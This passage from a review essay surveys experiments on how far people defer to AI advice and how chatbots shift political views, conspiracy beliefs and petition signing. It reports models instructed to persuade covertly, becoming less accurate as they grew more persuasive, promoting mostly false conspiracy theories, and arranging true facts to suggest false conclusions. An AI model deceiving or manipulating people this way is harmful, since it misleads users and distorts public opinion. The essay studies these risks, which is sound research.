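Those who gave in were still unsure, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100 before the robot spoke and 48 afterwards. People who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more often, although they gave these ratings after the task and may have been justifying what they had done. People who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who first thought they had seen enemies, which suggests some caution about killing.

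Holbrook and colleagues did not run a harmless version of the task, such as sorting pictures of cats and dogs, so we cannot tell whether the thought of killing made people follow the robot more or less. The images went by so quickly that people might have deferred to the robot just as often in a harmless task.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who knew their advisers well, having worked with either a robot or a human in training exercises for three months. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets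 changed again.

The robot was therefore about as influential as the human, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again.

### Political action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions and charities, whereas those in the DeepMind study were invented. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group talked to an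 AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition, first study | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition, second study | +19.7 percentage points |
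| Share of own bonus donated, first study | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) |
| Kept donations with the petition's organisation, first study | +11.3 percentage points |
| Gave a 25p donation to the organisation, second study | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks |
| Support for the petition, second study | +0.15 standard deviations |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition, but the other results were fairly consistent across petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments and found that the effects on signing in their own study matched or exceeded many of those from other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, although the experiments varied widely. However, the control group never discussed the petition, so some of the effect may have come from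 simply raising the subject, and a well-written leaflet might have gained some of the same signatures.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. In the first study, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Because each study compared so few conditions, and their effects on signing varied little, the studies could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

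But the strategies also seemed to work in different ways. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst way to gain signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Having them plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. When people said they had learned more from a conversation, it tended to change their opinions more, but not to gain more signatures.

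This is probably because the AI affected opinions and actions in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. Changing minds is difficult, but a manipulator could shift the balance of political activity without doing so, by using a chatbot to encourage only one side's supporters to act.

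Signing a petition is a real act because the campaign can use the signature, but it takes only a minute or two, a name and an email address, and the main drawback is some unwanted emails. A single signature also rarely decides anything, and the signer doesn't depend much on the AI being right. Someone who already wants to reduce child poverty loses almost nothing if the AI exaggerated a statistic, whereas someone who takes the wrong drug could end up in hospital. The results are good evidence that AI can prompt people to act on views they hold, but weak evidence that people would risk their health or savings on an AI's word. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects extend to harder choices such as vaccination.

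### Whether higher stakes reduce deference

Someone with a lot to lose might think harder and defer less, or she might distrust her own judgement and rely on whichever adviser seems most competent.

The evidence that stakes make people careful comes mostly from experiments with money. Better incentives reduced overreliance, and the DeepMind participants were less willing to give up a bonus than to change an opinion. But larger sums did not clearly make people more guarded. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave participants bonuses of between 50p and £4. For bonuses of £2 or £4, the AI raised donations by an average of 12p, or about 4% of the bonus. The average increase across all bonuses was 8p, which implies an increase of about 4p for the smaller ones, or about 5%, practically the same percentage given the rounding.

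The experiments on military force fit the second reading better, because participants who thought the robot was intelligent followed it more, even while they remained unsure. The DeepMind results are also compatible with this reading, since the AI had the least influence on the subject it seemed to know least about. But this reading doesn't imply that people will always prefer AI. In a third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted the more accurate AI answers more when a label said that a doctor had written them. A frightened patient looking for the most competent adviser might well choose a doctor over a chatbot.

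*Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* found that people relied on AI appropriately when a decision took little mental effort but tended to over-rely on it when the decision took a lot. Important decisions are often difficult, so people may defer to AI on them because they can't work out the answer, rather than because the stakes are high.

People also over-rely on AI when almost nothing is at stake. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter on museum chatbots, describes art museum visitors who saw the results of an unreliable emotion-detection system. Many trusted its account of what they had felt over their own memory. This task differs too much from the high-stakes ones to tell whether overreliance is greater when the stakes are high or low.

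Both readings are probably right, but in different situations. Caution helps when a person can check the answer. When she can't, about all she can do is choose her adviser carefully. The voter with a question about the bus tax has little reason to check the answer or to be careful about whom she asks.

### Costly and irreversible choices

None of these experiments tested a choice that was both high-stakes and hard to undo. No participant took a medicine, moved their savings, fired a weapon or voted in a real election on an AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers could not justify causing real harm, which rules out giving people dangerous advice to see whether they follow it.

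Researchers could still study serious decisions by giving participants good advice. They might recruit people who are about to choose a pension fund, offer them a chatbot whose recommendations experts have checked, and randomly vary how competent it appears. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on human–AI collaboration, shows that experiments on investment can be run outside the laboratory.

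To separate the two readings, researchers could adapt the earlier test of vigilance. They would vary how much participants lose by following a wrong answer, from nothing to perhaps a day's pay, and let only half of them check the answer. If higher stakes make people careful, participants should defer less as the possible loss grows, at least when they can check. If higher stakes make people rely on a competent adviser, those who can't check should defer more. The researchers could refund any losses afterwards, as long as participants didn't know that in advance.

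## Experiments in which AI argues about politics

Most experiments on AI and politics first ask people for their opinion, then measure how far an AI can move it. A voter who already opposes a bus tax would have to change her mind to agree with a chatbot that supports it, while a voter who has never thought about the tax can accept what the chatbot tells her.

### The usual design

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with an AI instructed to persuade them to take one side, and rate the statement again. A control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. If average support for a bus tax rose from 35 to 47 after a persuasive conversation, and from 35 to 37 in the control group, the effect would be 10 points.

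Researchers often describe shifts in attitude as percentage points, although they are points on the attitude scale. The size of the shift also depends on whether participants already agree with the AI. Some researchers always have the AI argue against the participant's position. Others choose the AI's side in advance, so some participants already agree with it and their attitudes can't shift much further.

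### Training, instructions, model size and personal data

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025, *Science*), examined what makes an AI persuasive. The researchers had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average.

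Averaged across conditions, a conversation moved people's views by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved views by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model.

The table shows how changes to the AI affected its persuasiveness and accuracy. Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant with a particular manner.

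| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if post-training is the same |
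| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | – |
| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion (open-source models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. The versions were about the same size, but the gain in persuasiveness was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. A company may therefore change its chatbot's persuasiveness a good deal through post-training, perhaps without meaning to.

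Outsiders can use some of the same methods. For the second row of the table, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies for each turn, and a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would persuade the person most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government can therefore argue well without a leading company's model, but it would still have to get people to talk to the model it uses.

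Personal information made the AI surprisingly little more persuasive. The researchers gave it participants' initial ratings and their reasons, and in some versions also trained it on facts such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than 1 point. This counts against the fear, familiar from the Cambridge Analytica affair, that someone with enough data could find the argument that would sway each voter. But even an AI without this information could respond to what people told it during the conversation, and an assistant may have far more information about a regular user than these models were given.

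### The trade-off with accuracy

Fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims across all the conversations as accurate. The changes that made an AI more persuasive mostly made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), whereas the average AI made 5.6, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

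The inaccuracies may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, someone who asked only for a persuasive chatbot would also get a fair amount of misinformation.

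### Presidential candidates

Views about presidential candidates changed less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments they ran before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

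Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale after three rounds of messages. Among likely Trump voters, the chatbot that favoured Harris produced a shift of 3.9 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. However, on this scale, where 100 means certain to vote for Harris, a Trump supporter who moved from 10 to 14 would still vote for Trump.

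In Canada and Poland, too, chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. The effects were larger, reaching double digits, for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, which may explain the difference.

In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. So if a company gave two campaigns the same chatbot with the same instructions, one side's voters could still hear more falsehoods.

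### Contests with debaters and canvassers

An effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a good human persuader could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten British policy issues that everyone argued about, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

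| Persuader | Effect on views (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's ability separately, and none was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

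The last row of the table suggests why. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait and write replies of roughly human length, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, rather than from a subtler understanding of people.

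The chat software may have exaggerated this advantage, since people could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with ready-made answers would be faster. All the conversations were written and between strangers, so they don't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a canvasser on the doorstep.

In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21p. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their petition study that facts about the issue itself did comparatively little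 to make people act.

### Comparison with campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach voters mostly through advertisements rather than conversations with champion debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. They reported the share of people who supported a policy rather than points on a scale.

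A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds increased support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. A conversation with an AI increased it by 20.3 points. But the conversation typically ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it also took more of the participant's time. The AI had a larger effect per person reached, but it is unclear which method has a larger effect per minute.

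In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's own view on immigrants' tuition fees or the minimum wage. Relative to a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These estimates are imprecise, but the order was the same on both issues. All four were among the most capable models of late 2025, so persuasiveness evidently doesn't increase in proportion to general ability.

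### How the arguments work

Suppose a man tells the AI that he opposes the bus tax because the buses run half empty. Within a second, the AI replies with 300 words, acknowledging his concern and making six claims about passenger numbers, road repairs and a similar tax in another city. He can't check them without leaving the conversation. He might be able to dispute one but not all six, so he raises another objection, about the cost to poor families, and the AI responds with six claims about that. After six rounds he has read about 37 claims, many of them new to him and most of them chosen to answer something he said. He still dislikes the tax, but he is less sure of his reasons, and his rating of the tax rises from 30 to 43.

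The best evidence concerns the number of claims a persuader makes. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the contest with experts, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims.

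Later claims may add less to the AI's effect than earlier ones. Limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, which is less than 0.2 points for each lost claim. But the limit changed both the length of the replies and the delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much speed alone matters.

It is less certain how much answering each objection adds to persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, but the conversation was also much longer. To isolate the benefit of answering objections, researchers would have to compare a conversation with an equally long essay.

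Several things could explain why many claims persuade better than a few. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. The last would suit a manipulator best, because the claims would hardly need to be good.

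Telling an AI to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. When Chen and colleagues gave their models the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Without the instruction, GPT-5 had often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative, and conversations with such appeals tended to change views most. The prominence of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much views changed. These are correlations, and an AI may well make such appeals mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Still, they suggest that an instruction to supply facts can displace a more persuasive approach.

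### Moving part of the way

The man in the example had an opinion, heard reasons against it, and partly changed his mind, so he did not simply take the AI's answer at face value. But in the puzzle experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually accepted its answer completely, even when it was wrong.

People didn't need to regard the AI as an authority to be persuaded by it. Participants in the contest with experts did not know whether a person or a machine was writing to them, and the AI still changed their views. This fits theories of epistemic vigilance, according to which people respond to the content of arguments. But participants judged that content poorly. They were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They had no way to check the facts, so they seem to have judged the arguments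 by whether they sounded good.

Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Many of those who changed sides had probably started near the middle of the scale, so moving part of the way toward the position was enough.

### Conspiracy theories

An AI that relies on facts might be expected to do worse when it argues for a side whose claims are mostly false, and conspiracy theories offer a way to test this. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which had resisted most earlier attempts at correction. Later variations of the experiment found that the AI succeeded mainly because it used facts and evidence.

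In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to doubt them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory (points) | Change when AI argued against it (points) |
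|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage. Very large changes of mind were more common when GPT-4o argued against a theory, but people who heard it argue for one rated its arguments as stronger and more informative. The participants had no firm view, so they resemble undecided voters more than committed partisans.

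Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. In 15% of conversations it didn't really try, and sometimes it ended up arguing against the theory after it began laying out accurate facts. When it did try, it was still 64% as effective as usual, because it arranged mostly true statements to suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker who reviewed each statement in such a conversation might find few errors.

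Claude had the largest effect of any model when promoting theories, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's. The models differ in other ways, but this again suggests that telling more lies doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2, the fourth recent model in the study, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions from its customers, but the model might not resist the company itself, which could train it differently.

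In these experiments, people who said they trusted AI more shifted their views further toward whatever position the AI argued for, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. In surveys, users report more trust in chatbots than non-users do, so the heaviest users may be less easily persuaded than their stated trust suggests.

The AI was better at making people believe a theory than at making them willing to share it. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI had argued for one, the proportion rose by less than 9 points even with the most effective models, and that rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they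 believe, which would limit how far a chatbot's false claims spread beyond its users.

AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of activist Charlie Kirk. In each case, an AI reduced belief in participants' own conspiracy theories by about 7 points and did better than a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people to wait for reliable information.

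### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in the American election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants in their contest with experts for their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to charity four and a half months later.

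These figures suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly but a small part lasts. If 40% of the change in views survived the first month and it kept fading at the same rate, only about 1% would remain after five months. Participants kept about 14% for at least that long, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and models. The lasting change is also evidence that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

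The fading of the effect matters little to someone who wants to win a vote if the conversation takes place in the final week before it, but matters much more to someone who wants to change what a country believes. This would take repeated conversations, and these experiments don't show whether later conversations add to the effect of the first or only restore what has faded.

### Paid participants and a chosen topic

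All these studies paid people to take part and gave them a topic to discuss. Payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking, since participants in the *Science* study could have stopped after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average. But people who sign up for surveys may be unusually willing to discuss policy with a stranger, and few of them would have spent nine minutes on their assigned policy if nobody had asked. Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Velez and colleagues found a large effect with the usual design, but very little effect when their chatbot had to work its arguments into conversations that people had started for their own reasons.

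In the usual design, participants also hear no opposing arguments after the AI's. In an election, a voter would hear from the other side, and perhaps from its chatbot. The conspiracy experiments come closest to testing this. After standard or unrestricted GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level. That is encouraging about rival messages, but an opponent's chatbot could not make the first chatbot retract its claims.

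## Experiments that change how far people trust the AI

People who say they trust AI tend to be easier for it to persuade. The conspiracy experiments found this, and so did *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 people each talked with one of four chatbots. But trusting people may just be more agreeable, and a human might have persuaded them as easily. To test whether trust itself matters, researchers tell some participants something that should make them trust the AI less, then have the same AI argue with everyone. If it persuades the warned group less, trust explains some of its persuasive effect.

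### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds of messages. The researchers told it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

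Before the conversation, chance decided which of four screens a participant saw:

- a blank waiting screen
- a notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, without saying in which direction
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed
- a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party

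The information participants read about Altman was true. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
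| General notice about bias | About 1.17 | About 2% (could be chance) |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The figure for the general notice comes from the regression results in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

The strongest warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had strongly agreed with a mistaken belief, 22.1% of those who saw this warning gave the belief up entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen. Most of the AI's influence remained, though, since people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party moved 72% as far as people who had read nothing.

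That percentage may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose participants who agreed with a mistaken belief, and people selected this way tend to give milder answers when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how large this drift was. If it accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, the conversation itself would have moved people by 0.9 points, and the strongest warning would have removed 38% of this effect instead of 28%.

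Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT wrote. The warning also worked about equally well whether or not people had trusted chatbots beforehand. This may be because trust was measured by asking whether chatbots give reliable information, which is largely a matter of competence, while the warning was about whose interests ChatGPT served.

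### Labels that name a human or an AI

Researchers can also test the role of trust by keeping a message the same and changing its stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o in favour of a policy such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

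The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label reduced the effect by about 1 point compared with the human label, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The researchers had picked policies on which few people had firm views. A voter who has never thought about a bus tax, for example, would probably be about as receptive to a leaflet if she knew that an AI had written it.

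*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in conversations. Each of 955 participants talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described it to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45% clearly wrote about the expert as a human afterwards, while 21% suspected an AI.

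But two other teams found that the label mattered, in opposite directions. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said there is little point in trying to change an AI's position, because it cannot really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed.

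In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that an AI label made a chatbot less persuasive, although they had expected the label to help as well. The chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief in these theories fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

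Some of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The more credulous people who remained may have been easier to persuade. The two groups were similar in age, education and initial belief, but Ballot and colleagues did not report comparing them on general trust. If the gap is real, the subject matter may explain it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, which would fit the earlier finding that people trusted AI medical answers more when the answers were attributed to a doctor.

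AI labels are therefore an unreliable defence against false claims and may even backfire. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes a study in which an AI label made false claims seem more factual.

### Warnings about mistakes and warnings about motives

Companies already warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's disclaimer and a longer explanation of why AI output can be biased or invented. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read a one-sided article, mostly written by ChatGPT, in favour of cutting taxes for companies and the rich. In the second experiment, the article cited a made-up professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%.

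The disclaimer had no detectable effect. The lesson reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about taxes. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more suspicious but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. A correction afterwards, which told readers that much of the evidence was false and gave the main criticisms of the policy, did reduce the article's influence. Only people who received both the lesson and the correction had views indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the misleading article.

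The lesson may have helped a little on its own. In the second experiment, the lesson reduced the article's influence by an estimated 0.25 standard deviations and the correction reduced it by 0.36, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got nearly the opposite result with a warning of only a few sentences. It told people that language models make honest mistakes, but that someone can also instruct them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may present only one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which tried to change their views. Across both experiments, warning people beforehand reduced the change in views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could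 be due to chance.

The reduction may be smaller than a half. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change in views by 2.1 points. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so by this measure the reduction is about a quarter. The two methods probably give different results because they weight the topics differently.

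| Warning | General trust in AI | Influence of the AI's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" (Spearing and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Lesson on bias and invented facts (Spearing and colleagues) | Fell | No clear change |
| ChatGPT favours the other party, with details about Altman (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Fell slightly | Fell by 28% |
| AI can be told to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | No clear change | Fell by 48% |

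So a warning can lower trust without reducing influence, and vice versa. The warnings that clearly reduced influence gave people a reason to think the AI might be taking sides. Epistemic vigilance and truth-default theory both predict this.

The comparison is imperfect because Spearing and colleagues used an article, and readers can't argue with an article. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment provides better evidence because it tested both kinds of warning. The general notice about bias had no effect, while the partisan warning worked. However, people may not need to know which side the AI is on. Orchinik and Rand told some participants exactly what the AI would argue for, and this gave them no detectable extra protection.

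Warnings that only make people trust AI less may also lead them to reject good answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health information in which warnings about risks reduced trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people in general more confident about when to rely on them. Only people who knew more about AI became more confident, and they also lost less trust than those who knew less.

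Longer teaching might work better. The students in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Two days later, they managed their use of a chatbot better than other students while solving science problems. This result is encouraging for ordinary errors, but the study didn't test whether the workshop helps against a chatbot used to persuade.

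Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before talking to the AI, and the researchers did not test whether it would still protect them weeks later. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to warn them that its chatbot might be trying to persuade them, so schools, journalists or a regulator would have to provide the warning.

### Slanted summaries in search results

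In all these experiments, the AI argued for something. An AI summary at the top of a search page usually seems only to report what is known, so readers have less reason to suspect persuasion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had no summary.

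| Outcome, compared with no summary (standard deviations) | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

People who read about benefits therefore ended up about half a standard deviation more favourable than people who read about harms. That gap is a rough estimate of how far a search company could shift readers' opinions by choosing one slant over the other. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in strength, although the table shows a larger effect for summaries of harms.

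Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position had no clear effect on intentions or support for policies. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, which is consistent with them taking the answer at face value. Summaries of harms did not show this pattern.

The effects of the summaries also varied with people's trust in AI. Summaries of benefits had a clear effect on attitudes only among people whose trust was above a certain level. For summaries of harms, trust made no clear difference to attitudes, but more trusting people changed their intentions and their support for policies more. Xu and colleagues measured trust without trying to change it, so, as with other correlations, something else about trusting people could explain these differences. Participants were also responding to a page the researchers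 had given them, and at home they might have skipped the summary.

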